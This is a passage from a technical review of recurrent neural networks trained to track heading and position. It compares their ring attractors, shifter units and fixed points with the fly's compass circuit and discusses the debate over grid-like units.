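The trained network's shifters also directly inhibit the compass units behind the bump. This is a prediction about the fly, where Cueva and colleagues noted that experiments had not yet found such connections. Later evidence counts against it. Turner-Evans and colleagues measured which genes were active in each cell type and found that both PEN types produce acetylcholine, as do EPG neurons, so their connections are probably excitatory. Much of the fly's inhibition comes from other cells, including the Δ7 neurons. According to the connectome, Δ7 neurons receive input from EPG neurons in a cosine-shaped pattern and should send their strongest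 signal to the side of the ring opposite the bump. That would suppress activity far from the bump on both sides, rather than specifically behind it as it moves.

Excitatory shifters and broad inhibition could still have the same combined effect as the trained network's mixed connections. The shifter output in the cosine model can be written as

$$\cos(x-\delta)=\big[1+\cos(x-\delta)\big]-1$$

The term in brackets is never negative, so excitatory connections could supply it, while other cells supply the −1 as uniform inhibition. This inhibition would have to rise and fall with the shifters' activity for the two circuits to match exactly. The trained network can combine both terms in one unit because Cueva and colleagues let every unit excite some units and inhibit others. The network's inhibitory connections may therefore correspond to a pathway through several cell types in the fly.

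Inhibition behind the bump may be more important in zebrafish. The heading cells that Mei and colleagues analysed are inhibitory, so any shifters among them would have to move the bump by inhibition, as in Song and Wang's hand-built model.

Cueva and colleagues also predicted how connections between clockwise and counterclockwise shifters depend on the two shifters' preferred headings and turn directions. Turner-Evans and colleagues found that PEN_a neurons connect to one another in the noduli, a pair of small structures outside the ring, but the function of these connections was unclear, and their existence alone doesn't confirm the predicted pattern.

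Researchers know the exact strength and sign of every connection in the trained network, which is a major advantage over the fly as an object of study. For the fly's connections, they must estimate strengths from the synapse counts in wiring maps. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, modelled the EPG and Δ7 neurons with a separate scaling factor for each of the four kinds of connection within and between the two cell types. They found three versions of the circuit that matched the observed EPG activity but predicted different activity in the inhibitory Δ7 neurons. A trained network could likewise reproduce the fly's compass activity with a different circuit.

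*From Synapses to Dynamics* shows that the fly's real wiring can support heading tracking despite its irregularities. It builds a model from the fly's connection map and estimates the missing properties for whole cell types rather than for individual neurons. The model holds a bump of activity and accurately adds up a range of turning speeds. The paper also simulates removing particular cell types. Biologists had already identified these types, whereas Cueva and colleagues had to define their classes from the network's activity.

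### Silencing cell types in the fly

Turner-Evans and colleagues also silenced whole cell types in walking flies, which allows a closer comparison with the network's lesions. They blocked the output of the EPG neurons with a genetic change that stops cells from releasing their chemical signals at high temperatures. The bump disappeared, and activity instead rose throughout the ring whenever the fly turned and fell shortly afterwards. This resembles the diffuse activity after the compass lesion in the trained network, and suggests that EPG neurons help to create the bump rather than copying it from elsewhere.

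Turner-Evans and colleagues got a very different result when they silenced the PEN_b neurons, the other PEN type. The bump almost vanished in darkness, whether the fly was turning or still, but it remained clearly visible when the fly could see a bright stripe that moved with its turns. By tuning alone, PEN_b neurons would count as shifters, because they respond jointly to heading and angular velocity, as PEN_a neurons do. Yet in the trained network, the bump survived the loss of both shifter classes without any visual input.

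The wiring of PEN_b neurons may explain why they matter for holding the bump. EPG neurons excite PEG neurons, which excite PEN_b neurons, which excite the EPG neurons again. This loop can reinforce the bump even when the fly is still. A cell tuned like a shifter can therefore be essential for storing the heading, so the shifter label doesn't reliably identify a cell's function. In the trained network, by contrast, much of the reinforcement comes directly from other compass units.

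Blocking the Δ7 neurons left the fly with a single bump of normal width, but the bump was weaker and moved erratically. If these neurons were the main source of inhibition, the fly should have developed a larger bump or several bumps. Turner-Evans and colleagues concluded that other sources of inhibition must also shape the bump. Such redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret, because a cell type can contribute to a job without being essential to it.

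### Learning connections between built-in cell types

The wiring pattern does not depend on training with gradient descent. Vafidis and colleagues obtained a similar one with a learning rule that uses only signals available at each connection. The rule changes the strength *W* of a connection to a heading cell by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,\big[f(V_a)-f(pV_d)\big]\,P$$

Here *f*(*Vₐ*) is the cell's firing rate, which depends mainly on visual input during training. *f*(*pV_d*) is the rate predicted from the input of other heading cells and rotation cells, which correspond to shifters. *P* is the signal arriving through the connection, and η sets the speed of learning. The cell's active incoming connections strengthen when it fires more than predicted and weaken when it fires less.

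During a counterclockwise turn, the visual signal moves to heading cells ahead of the old bump. If the predicted activity lags, these cells fire more than predicted, so their connections from the active counterclockwise rotation cells strengthen. Cells behind the bump fire less than predicted, and their connections from the same rotation cells weaken until they become inhibitory. Turns in both directions at every heading produce the full pattern of excitation ahead of the bump and inhibition behind it. After about 20 hours of simulated experience, the heading cells had also developed local excitation with inhibition on either side.

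Vafidis and colleagues tested part of this pattern with a more selective lesion than Cueva and colleagues used. They removed only the long-range part of the rotation cells' excitation. The model became less accurate during fast turns but not during slow ones. They suggest that the long-range connections prepare cells farther ahead to become active in rapid succession. The trained network's broad shifter connections might also help it track fast turns.

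The network's performance also depended on precise weights. When Vafidis and colleagues added noise to the learned connections, errors in darkness spread faster, with their diffusion coefficient rising from 24.5 to 82.3 square degrees per second. The bump also failed to follow turns slower than about 60°/s, whereas without the noise it failed only below 30°/s.

Because the cell types were built in, the model tests only how the wiring between them develops. Each rotation cell received input from one heading cell and a velocity signal through fixed connections, so it was tuned to both heading and velocity before learning began. The model also allowed the same cell to excite some cells and inhibit others, as Cueva and colleagues' network did. The agreement between the two models therefore suggests that inhibition behind the bump is a natural solution when cells can do both, but it doesn't strengthen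 the prediction that the fly's excitatory PEN neurons provide that inhibition directly.

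## What is shared across many networks trained on the same task

Cueva and colleagues used wiring plots and lesions to describe a ring attractor moved by shifters, but only in a single network. Studies that train dozens or thousands of networks on one task usually ignore individual units and compare how each network's overall activity changes over time. For heading and other circular variables, most well-trained networks contain a ring of slowly changing states, but the details of the ring vary across networks.

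### Finding the ring

A fixed point is a state that doesn't change while the network receives no new input. It is stable if activity returns to it after any small disturbance. A saddle is a fixed point that activity approaches from some directions and leaves along others. A slow manifold is a set of states along which activity drifts slowly enough to serve as memory, although most of the states aren't fixed points.

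In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) looked for these structures by running each trained network without noise from 1,024 starting points, for 16 times the length of a training trial. They kept the states where the network was moving at less than a thousandth of its top speed in the same run, and fitted a closed curve through them. At 1,024 points along the curve, they checked whether the network's output heading drifted clockwise or counterclockwise. A fixed point lies wherever the drift changes direction. It is stable if the drift on both sides leads towards it, and a saddle if the drift leads away.

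They also checked whether activity returns to the ring after a disturbance. Near any point on the ring in a good approximation to a ring attractor, small disturbances along the ring grow or shrink very slowly, if at all, while those in every other direction shrink much faster.

The velocity input is zero during this analysis, so the results show how a network holds a heading, not how it updates one. Either a compass ring with two shifter populations or two shifter rings with no compass units would produce a slow ring, so finding a slow ring doesn't show which kinds of units support it.

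### Why an exact ring attractor breaks

A network of two units, which Ságodi and colleagues use as an illustration, shows why exact attractors are fragile. Each unit receives a constant input of 1 and inhibits the other with strength *a*:

$$\tau\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1+[1-a\,x_2]_+\qquad\qquad \tau\frac{dx_2}{dt}=-x_2+[1-a\,x_1]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. If *a* is exactly 1, every pair of non-negative activities that adds up to 1 is a fixed point, so the network can store any number between 0 and 1 as the activity of the first unit. A 1% change in *a* in either direction destroys this continuous memory. If *a* is 1.01, any difference between the units grows until one is fully active and the other is silent. If *a* is 0.99, the difference shrinks until both units settle near 0.5.

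However, the memory fails slowly. The line of fixed points has become a slow manifold, along which the difference between the units grows or shrinks at 1% of the rate at which a single unit changes. If a single unit has a time constant of 250 milliseconds, the stored difference shrinks with a time constant of 25 seconds, so it loses only 4% in the first second.

Ring attractors break in the same way. When Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the connections in a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, the continuous ring of fixed points collapsed into 2 to 12 separate points. The number depended on which connections changed and on the relative sizes of those changes, but it stayed the same when all the changes were scaled up or down together within a range.

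A theorem from dynamical systems explains why a ring survives small changes in the connections. If activity returns to the original ring quickly enough, a small change leaves a closed loop very close to it, and activity still returns to that loop. The loop must either have stable fixed points and saddles alternating around it, or have no fixed points, in which case activity circulates endlessly in what is called a limit cycle.

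Earlier researchers had reported a ring attractor in a network trained to remember an angle, but *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, joined by two paths that formed a loop. Given enough time, almost every remembered angle in such a network would drift to the same value.

The theorem covers only sufficiently small changes, and in some networks even a 1% change is too large. Yad and Nabila trained networks with the fly's wiring to hold a heading, with errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 steps. Increasing or decreasing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. Training with noise, which included random changes in the overall strength of the weights, made the networks less sensitive to such changes but also less precise. Networks trained without noise had a median error of 0.6°, which rose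 to 67° when all the weights shrank by 5%. Those trained with the strongest noise had a median error of 21.4°, which rose to 22° after the same change.

Yad and Nabila also repeated one lesion across many networks. They silenced the Δ7 neurons, the fly's broadly connected inhibitory cells, in the 31 networks that had met their criteria for a ring attractor. The error increased in all 31, and 26 no longer met the criteria. Cueva and colleagues did not repeat their lesions across many networks, but the cell types in Yad and Nabila's networks came from the fly's anatomy rather than from training.

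### The same ring with different resting points

Ságodi and colleagues compared these rings across several types of network trained to track or remember an angle. They trained plain recurrent networks with three activation functions (ReLU, tanh and rectified tanh), along with two kinds of gated network, the LSTM and the GRU. A gate is a learned control that multiplies a unit's activity and so determines how much of its past value the unit keeps. For each type, they trained 10 networks at each of three sizes: 64, 128 and 256 units. (The LSTMs had half as many units, to keep the number of weights similar.)

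One task was to integrate angular velocity over 256 steps. The other was modelled on experiments in which an animal remembers a target on a circle and later looks towards it. The networks had to remember the target's angle for 50 to 400 steps. Random noise disturbed the units' activity throughout training, which favours solutions that recover from disturbances.

The networks that learned the tasks well had a slow ring, usually with alternating stable points and saddles. The number and position of these points varied widely, even among networks of the same type and size. In a few networks trained on the memory task, activity instead kept circulating in small loops, and which loop it followed stored the angle.

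These differences had little effect during a normal trial. Ságodi and colleagues proved a simple limit on the error:

$$\text{average error after time } t\ \le\ t\times\text{fastest drift speed on the ring}$$

If the stored heading never drifts faster than 0.5° per second, for example, the average error after 12.5 seconds can't exceed 6.25°. The limit depends only on the drift speed, so networks with different numbers of fixed points can perform equally well over a training trial.

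Over longer periods, the fixed points matter more. Suppose two networks both have a top drift speed of 0.5° per second, and the speed rises and falls smoothly between evenly spaced fixed points. One network has four stable headings and the other has eight. Without noise, their average errors would be:

| Stable headings | After 12.5 seconds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9° | 22.5° |
| 8 | 3.8° | 11.3° |

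A test at the training length would barely distinguish these networks, but the first would eventually make errors twice as large. In the trained networks, error at 256 steps also stayed within the limit set by the drift speed, while the eventual error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. In a network with a limit cycle, the stored heading keeps moving, so the error can eventually reach 180°.

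Ságodi and colleagues argue that all these networks approximate a ring attractor. They reason that cancelling the drift would turn the slow ring into an exact ring attractor, and that this would change the dynamics by no more than the fastest drift speed. A ring attractor therefore describes the networks' behavior well over the length of a trial, even though none of them contains one.

The evidence has some limits. The detailed analysis of the ring's shape covered only a representative set of networks, and the method failed to trace the ring correctly in at least one. All the networks also had linear outputs, which rules out some solutions that need a more complex readout.

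### Smooth rings and broken rings

Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, used the same two tasks and a similar analysis but were more pessimistic about gated networks. They compared GRUs and LSTMs with a network based on divisive normalisation, a process in which the activity of a group of neurons divides the input to each one. Brain circuits seem to use it to keep their responses within a workable range. Leaving out noise, the activity *R* of each unit in the new network follows

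$$\tau_i\frac{dR_i}{dt}=-R_i+\frac{\sum_j J_{ij}\,f(R_j)+I_i(t)}{\eta_i+G_i}$$

where *J* contains the excitatory connections, *f* is the activation function, *I* is the outside input and η is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor *G* tracks a weighted sum of the units' activity, so strong activity automatically reduces the effect of further input.

Gu and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of type, size and activation function. On angular velocity integration, the GRUs and LSTMs broke the ring into discrete states, with stable points separated by saddles. The normalised networks had smoother rings with slower drift. Many of their fixed points were "marginal", meaning that nearby activity neither clearly returns nor clearly moves away, and some networks had limit cycles.

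The boundary between stable and marginal points, like that between compass units and shifters, depends partly on definition. Gu and colleagues called a point marginal if the slowest disturbance grew or shrank by at most 0.1% per step. If it shrank by 0.1% per step, a heading stored 10° from a weakly attracting point would still be 7.7° away after 256 steps but only 1.3° away after 2,048. A marginal point can therefore behave like part of a continuous ring during a trial and like a discrete resting point later.

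They also found more saddles than stable points in the normalised networks. On a ring that attracts activity everywhere, the two must alternate, so there would be equal numbers of each. Some weakly stable points may have been classified as marginal, or some parts of the ring may not have attracted activity. The fixed-point counts are therefore better evidence of a difference between network types than of the exact shape of each ring.

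To test whether division was responsible, Gu and colleagues replaced it with subtraction. After training on velocity integration, every subtractive network had a ring broken up by stable points. After training on the memory task, which has no input during the delay, the subtractive and normalised networks had almost the same smooth rings. Division therefore seems to help most when the network has to keep updating what it stores. But the subtractive networks' test errors were similar or slightly lower, so a smooth ring didn't make the networks more accurate.

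Discrete states were even an advantage over long periods. When Gu and colleagues extended the integration task to about 2,000 steps, the error of the normalised networks kept growing, because nothing on a smooth ring stops noise from gradually moving the stored heading. In the other networks, the heading settled into a nearby stable state, which added a small rounding error at first but limited the error later.

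Ságodi and colleagues and Gu and colleagues agree that the speed of drift limits errors in the short term and that the arrangement of fixed points determines them in the long term. Both groups also found discrete fixed points in GRUs and LSTMs. Ságodi and colleagues regard these networks as approximate ring attractors, whereas Gu and colleagues describe their rings as shattered, but much of that disagreement is about what to call the same structure.

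Gu and colleagues found a reliable ring in about 90% of the normalised networks but in fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs, even though slow states had to cover only a quarter of the circle to pass. Ságodi and colleagues reported that their GRUs and LSTMs shared the slow ring of the plain networks, but they analysed only networks whose error was below about 1% of the target's variance, which corresponds to a typical heading error of at most 6°. The networks that met this cutoff may have been the ones with good rings. By comparison, Gu and colleagues' normalised networks with 128 units had an average error of 2.8% in noisy tests, although the turns and the noise were different.

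Gu and colleagues also found that their GRUs and LSTMs did not learn the memory task at all, and attribute this to a built-in tendency towards discrete states. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ságodi and colleagues' plain networks learned a nearly identical task using discrete states. The failure may have more to do with the difficulty of training gated networks on long delays with gradient descent.

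### Measuring how much solutions differ

Fixed points that vary between networks are an example of solution degeneracy, in which networks perform equally well but differ internally. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, showed that the differences can be much more fundamental. They trained 400 networks on each of three tasks involving memory or timing. In one task, the networks had to remember the strength of a pulse and compare it with the strength of a later pulse. Some stored the strength as a slow point, and others stored it as a limit cycle. Both kinds performed well on the training trials, but with stronger pulses and longer delays, the output of a network that used limit cycles began to oscillate.

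In 2019, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained thousands of networks on a few standard tasks. They found that the geometry of the activity varied with the architecture, but the arrangement of fixed points was largely the same. Turner and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because they used other tasks and tested their networks on unfamiliar inputs.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured what makes solutions more or less varied, using 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: remembering several on-off signals, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses and path integration. The path integration task was to track position in two or three dimensions, not heading. For each condition, the researchers trained 50 networks from different seeds, stopped training at the same level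 of error, and compared the networks in three ways.

For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or delays and measured how much the error varied between networks. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts how each network's activity changes from one step to the next, then compared the rules of every pair of networks after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. For weights, they compared the recurrent connections after renumbering the units to find the best match.

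| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal responses, rather than leaving the network to rely on the random ones it starts with. Huang and colleagues controlled the strength of feature learning by rescaling the networks' outputs and learning rates. They also held it constant when comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks otherwise tend to rely more on their initial responses, which can make their dynamics more varied.

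A harder task, such as one with more signals to remember, can be solved by fewer kinds of dynamics, so trained networks become more alike in how their activity changes over time. Their weights become less alike, partly because harder tasks require more feature learning, which moves each network further from its random starting point. If heading networks follow this pattern, similar dynamics would not imply similar wiring.

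Nor would similar dynamics imply similar cell types, because the comparison of dynamics ignores rotations. Suppose one network has a unit with activity cos θ, which depends only on heading, and another with activity *k*ω cos θ, which is silent at rest. Rotating these two activities by 45° produces their sum and their difference, apart from a constant factor:

$$(1+k\omega)\cos\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-k\omega)\cos\theta$$

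These are the counterclockwise and clockwise shifters from the two-population model. One network contains a compass unit and the other contains only shifters, but their dynamics count as identical under the comparison.

Comparing weights has the opposite problem. It lets researchers renumber units but not mix them, so it would detect the difference between these two networks, but it would also detect many differences unrelated to cell types. For instance, two networks could have the same proportions of compass units and shifters but preferred headings that cluster in different places around the circle, and their weights would not match. A comparison of cell types would have to be less strict than a comparison of weights but stricter than the other measure.

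### Memory without fixed points

Training many networks may not reveal every workable solution, because gradient descent tends to produce simple ones. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, developed a method for finding others. They train an ordinary network, then train a second on the same task with an added penalty if a linear formula can predict the first network's activity from the second's. The penalty leaves out the part of the activity that drives the output, which has to be similar if both networks give the right answers. They penalize each later network for resembling any of the earlier ones.

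One of the three tasks was to remember an angle during a delay. The 40 ordinary networks trained on it, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights, consistently stored the angle on a ring of slow states. The first alternative network had no such ring. Its activity rotated during the delay, and the pattern that represented each angle rotated with it. The network still worked because activity for different angles stayed in the same relative order.

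The alternative networks usually performed slightly worse than the ordinary ones under the training conditions. But with high noise and a long delay, the first alternative was clearly better at remembering angles. The second matched the ordinary networks or did worse, so it may just have learned the task poorly.

Compass units would be hard to define in a network whose units change their preferred angle during the delay. If a unit's preferred angle rotated through a full circle, its time-averaged tuning curve could be flat even though the unit carried information about the angle at every moment. Researchers would need to calculate its tuning separately for each point in the delay.

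Qian and Pehlevan didn't apply the method to heading integration, which restricts such solutions more. In the angle task, the network reports the angle only after the delay. A heading network must report the sine and cosine of the heading at every step through fixed output weights, so part of its activity must keep a constant relationship to heading, though other parts could still rotate.

Which solution counts as simple also depends on what training penalises. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses linear networks that store a number and reproduce it after a delay of length *T*. For long delays, the best way to keep the weights small is to store the number in a single pattern of activity that barely fades. A better way to keep activity low is to pass the number along a chain of patterns, each driving the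 next, and amplify it just in time for the output. For a network of *N* units, the lowest activity penalty is proportional to *T*/*N*, so longer chains reduce this penalty. But these networks need large weights and are more sensitive to noise.

Such chains save activity by keeping it low until the moment of output, but a heading network has to produce an output all the time, so the activity penalty that Cueva and colleagues used may not favour them. In the low-activity networks, the patterns that accounted for most of the activity were not the ones that most influenced the output. Likewise, the most strongly tuned units in a heading network may not be the most important.

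### Learning a compass without shifters

The networks above that integrate angular velocity receive it as an ordinary input. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, the size of each turn instead multiplies the learned connections, so the model needs no shifters. The approach comes from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A representation of the group of rotations assigns a pattern of activity to every heading and a transformation to every turn.

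Zhao and colleagues trained versions of their network with 10, 20, 50 and 100 units, and with different ranges of turn size. They also trained a version in which the units sit on a ring and connect only to their neighbours. In every version, the activity patterns for all the headings formed a ring. The ring is therefore not specific to networks that receive velocity as an ordinary input.

The model resembles Zhang's hand-built ring, except that training sets its connections. Building it from units with fixed connections would require additional units to multiply velocity by the heading pattern. Those units would respond jointly to velocity and heading, as shifters do. The model therefore does not show how a plain recurrent network, or a brain without rapidly changing connections, could avoid shifters.

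The model's ring also differs from a slow manifold because nothing pulls activity back to it. If the turn is zero, the update leaves every pattern of activity unchanged, whether or not it is on the ring. The model therefore has a perfect memory when the agent is still, but it can't correct errors.

This explains why the network's errors built up unless Zhao and colleagues repeatedly replaced its activity with the closest valid heading pattern. In the fully connected version with 100 units, this replacement cut the average error from 4° to almost zero when each turn was at most 7.2°, and from 44° to 0.6° when turns could reach 18°.

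### Counting the units

These studies compared rings, fixed points, weights or patterns of activity across the whole network. None reports how many compass and shifter units its networks contained, and several didn't involve heading.

Such a count would have to be separate for each type of network, because they can combine velocity and heading in different places. In a plain network, the units' thresholds or curved responses have to combine them. In a GRU or LSTM, velocity can also change the gates, which multiply activity that already depends on heading. In Gu and colleagues' networks, the divisor can depend on heading. If it is 1 at one heading and 2 at another, a velocity input of 0.2 has an effect of 0.2 at the first and 0.1 at the second. Gated or normalised networks might therefore need fewer shifters than plain ones, or none that stand out as a class.

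Ságodi and colleagues' experiment would be a good place to start, and their code is public. It includes 30 plain networks, ten at each of three sizes, with the same type of rectified tanh units that Cueva and colleagues used. Measuring every unit's velocity slope would show how much the proportion of units in each class varies between seeds and whether a gap separates the classes. The training error also included no activity penalty, so the same count would test whether compass and shifter units appear without one.

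## Large training sweeps and the dispute over grid-like units

Grid-like units appear in some networks trained to track position, and researchers have counted how often. No similar count exists for the cell types in heading networks. The results for grid-like units led to a dispute over whether the units come from the task itself or from the way researchers set it up, a question that also applies to heading networks.

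Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any point of a repeating triangular lattice, also called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. The cells form groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. An animal has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

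To look for grid-like units in an artificial network, researchers map each unit's average activity in every small patch of the arena floor. They correlate this map with shifted copies of itself, then correlate the resulting map with rotated copies of itself. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. The grid score is the lower of the correlations at 60° and 120° minus the highest of those at 30°, 90° and 150°. A clear triangular lattice scores high, and a square one scores below zero.

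### The first grid-like units

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) describes recurrent networks of tanh units trained to output an agent's coordinates from its velocity. Some units were active at locations that formed a regular lattice, but the lattice was often square. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network whose outputs imitated place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) then offered a mathematical explanation for such patterns.

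Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that Banino and colleagues' units had no higher grid scores than random noise smoothed into blotches. They obtained much more regular hexagonal lattices from a simpler network of 4,096 units whose activity could not be negative. The network's outputs imitated place cells with a centre-surround response, in which activity dips below baseline in a ring around the cell's preferred place.

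### A sweep of more than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network that learns to track position also develops grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. The networks varied in type (plain or one of three gated designs), activation function, training algorithm, random seed and, most importantly, output code:

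| Output code | What the network has to report |
|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates |
| Polar | distance and angle |
| Gaussian | activity of simulated place cells, each with one bell-shaped bump |
| Difference of Gaussians | the same, minus a wider bump |
| Difference of softmaxes | the same, after rescaling so that each set of bumps adds up to 1 across all the cells |

Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful at the task if its average error was under 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. The second test is very lenient: if a random map had a 0.1% chance of passing, a network of 1,024 units would have a 64% chance of containing at least one that did. Most of the networks learned to track position, but few passed even this lenient grid test.

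The output code had the biggest effect on whether grid cells developed. They appeared in some networks with difference-of-softmaxes outputs, but in none with Cartesian, polar or Gaussian outputs. Difference-of-Gaussians outputs look almost the same mathematically but rarely produced them. In a dense search of the settings where theory allowed lattices, one run out of 1,086 scored higher than the difference-of-softmaxes networks usually did. Two more runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds scored poorly.

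Real place cells vary more than any of these codes allow. Many have several firing fields, and field size varies both between cells and within a cell. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave each output cell four fields on average, with widths drawn from 6 cm to 1 metre, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid-like units.

The lattices also lacked the modules found in animals. Almost every network had a single spacing, and this spacing grew steadily with the width of the bumps in the output code. A researcher could therefore get nearly any spacing by choosing the bump width, so the spacing in a trained network does not predict the spacing in a brain.

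The overall share of networks with grid-like units is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which raised the share. Adding thousands of networks with Cartesian outputs would have lowered it. Comparing output codes is more informative because the result does not depend on how many networks in the sweep used each code.

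### How the output code selects a lattice

Both sides of the dispute use the same mathematics, which comes from the study of pattern formation. Sorscher and colleagues start with a single hidden unit and ask which map of activity would be most useful for producing the outputs. Let *P* be a table of the target cells' activities at every position, and let *g* be the unit's activity at every position, scaled to length 1. With the best possible output weights, the error is

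$$\lVert P-gg^{\mathsf T}P\rVert^2=\lVert P\rVert^2-g^{\mathsf T}\Sigma g,\qquad \Sigma=PP^{\mathsf T}$$

The matrix Σ measures how similar the target activity is at any two positions, and the best map *g* for a hidden unit maximizes *g*ᵀΣ*g*. If identical target cells cover a large arena evenly, the similarity of two positions depends only on the displacement between them, and the best maps are waves across the arena. A wave's usefulness depends on the power at its spatial frequency *k* in one target cell's tuning curve, so the hidden unit's map should be the strongest wave in that curve.

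For a Gaussian bump, power is highest at *k* = 0, which is a flat map with no pattern. Subtracting a wider bump can move the peak to a higher frequency. With the softmax rescaling, the narrow and wide bumps have equal totals, so they cancel at *k* = 0. Away from the walls, the strength of each frequency is approximately

$$\tilde p(k)=e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-e^{-s^2\sigma^2k^2/2}$$

where σ is the width of the narrow bump and *s* is how many times wider the other one is. For *s* = 2, the strongest wave has a wavelength of about 6.5σ. A width of 12 cm, which Schaeffer and colleagues found worked best, gives a wavelength of 78 cm and a triangular lattice with a spacing of about 91 cm. Doubling the width doubles both, which explains why the spacing followed the output code.

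The formula also shows why the rescaling matters. If both bumps have the same height and *s* = 2, the wide one has four times the total of the narrow one. The power at *k* = 0 is then about 100 times the power at the next peak, so the theory predicts no lattice. The totals cancel only if the narrow bump is four times as tall. It was 3.57 times as tall in Schaeffer and colleagues' one successful difference-of-Gaussians run.

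The best frequency fixes the wavelength but not the direction, because waves in all directions are equally useful. These waves can combine to form stripes, squares, triangles or irregular blotches. In a small arena with broad target cells, only a few long waves fit, mostly parallel to the walls, and they combine into square lattices like those of Cueva and Wei. With narrower centre-surround cells, many waves fit, and units whose activity can go negative develop irregular mixtures.

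Non-negative activity favours the triangular lattice. Three equal waves at 60° to one another add up to a map with tall peaks and shallow troughs. When maps are scaled to unit variance, the lowest point is −1.22 for this map, −1.41 for stripes and −2 for a square lattice. The triangular map therefore needs the smallest change to become non-negative. Sorscher and colleagues prove more generally that a weak penalty on negative activity favours three waves whose frequency vectors add up to zero. Since these vectors have the same length, they must form an equilateral triangle.

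This argument involves neither velocity nor recurrent connections. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed that a simple feedforward network that only reproduces place-cell activity, without tracking anything, develops the same lattices under the same conditions. The theory therefore explains how an output code and a constraint on activity shape a unit's map, regardless of the task.

### The reply and the rejoinder

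Sorscher and colleagues responded to the sweep in a November 2022 note. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group treated the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for the sweep's results. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that they objected to choosing an output code because it produces lattices, then presenting the lattices as a natural result of path integration. They said they had no objection to tuning itself.

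The two groups also disagreed about how sensitive the lattices are to target width. Sorscher and colleagues' note showed reliable lattices for widths from 11 to 13 cm. In the original sweep, which covered 8 to 20 cm, lattices disappeared at some widths. That sweep used smaller networks, with 1,024 units instead of 4,096, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it at the larger size and found the same sensitivity. These results are compatible, because lattices can form reliably across a 2 cm range and still disappear at some widths in a 12 cm range.

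Gaussian outputs were more contentious because they resemble real place cells more closely than centre-surround outputs do. The note's code produced square lattices from Gaussian outputs. It used a more complex network with the grid-like units in a separate layer after the recurrent one, and training randomly silenced half of that layer's units at a time. The lattices disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced this silencing, lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm. They write in the main text that these changes did not affect path integration, but in an appendix caption that a high learning rate improved it.

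They also trained the original, simpler networks with Gaussian outputs at widths from 5 to 50 cm. Neither non-negative units nor tanh units had higher grid scores than smoothed noise. The evidence therefore favours Schaeffer and colleagues on the narrower point that Gaussian outputs alone do not produce lattices. The theory allows for such lattices only under extra conditions, such as a small arena that limits which waves fit.

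The rejoinder found a gap in the theory's account of lattice shape. According to the theory, switching from tanh to non-negative units should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. In Schaeffer and colleagues' networks, the switch raised the scores for both, but raised the square scores more. They had trained these networks 20 times as long as Sorscher and colleagues had, so too little training can't explain the result. The mismatch may arise because the proof covers a single unit and a weak penalty, whereas a real network has thousands of units that share the task.

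The theory also depends on place cells having an inhibitory surround, and on the similarity between the population's responses at different locations following the same pattern everywhere in the arena. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, checked both assumptions against recordings of place cells and concluded that neither is likely to hold. This weakens the claim that the trained networks explain where an animal's grid cells come from, though it does not affect the mathematics.

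Sorscher and colleagues also argued that their networks fit recordings from animals. Weighted sums of the network's activity maps predicted the maps of 778 entorhinal neurons in rats almost as well as another rat's neurons did. But random maps with the same average and the same correlations across space did equally well. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that networks score well on such tests when their activity has many dimensions, which gives the regression more independent patterns to combine, and found preliminary evidence for this. Whether or not that explanation is right, a good fit of this kind is not evidence that the network has the right cell types.

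### Two meanings of "emerge"

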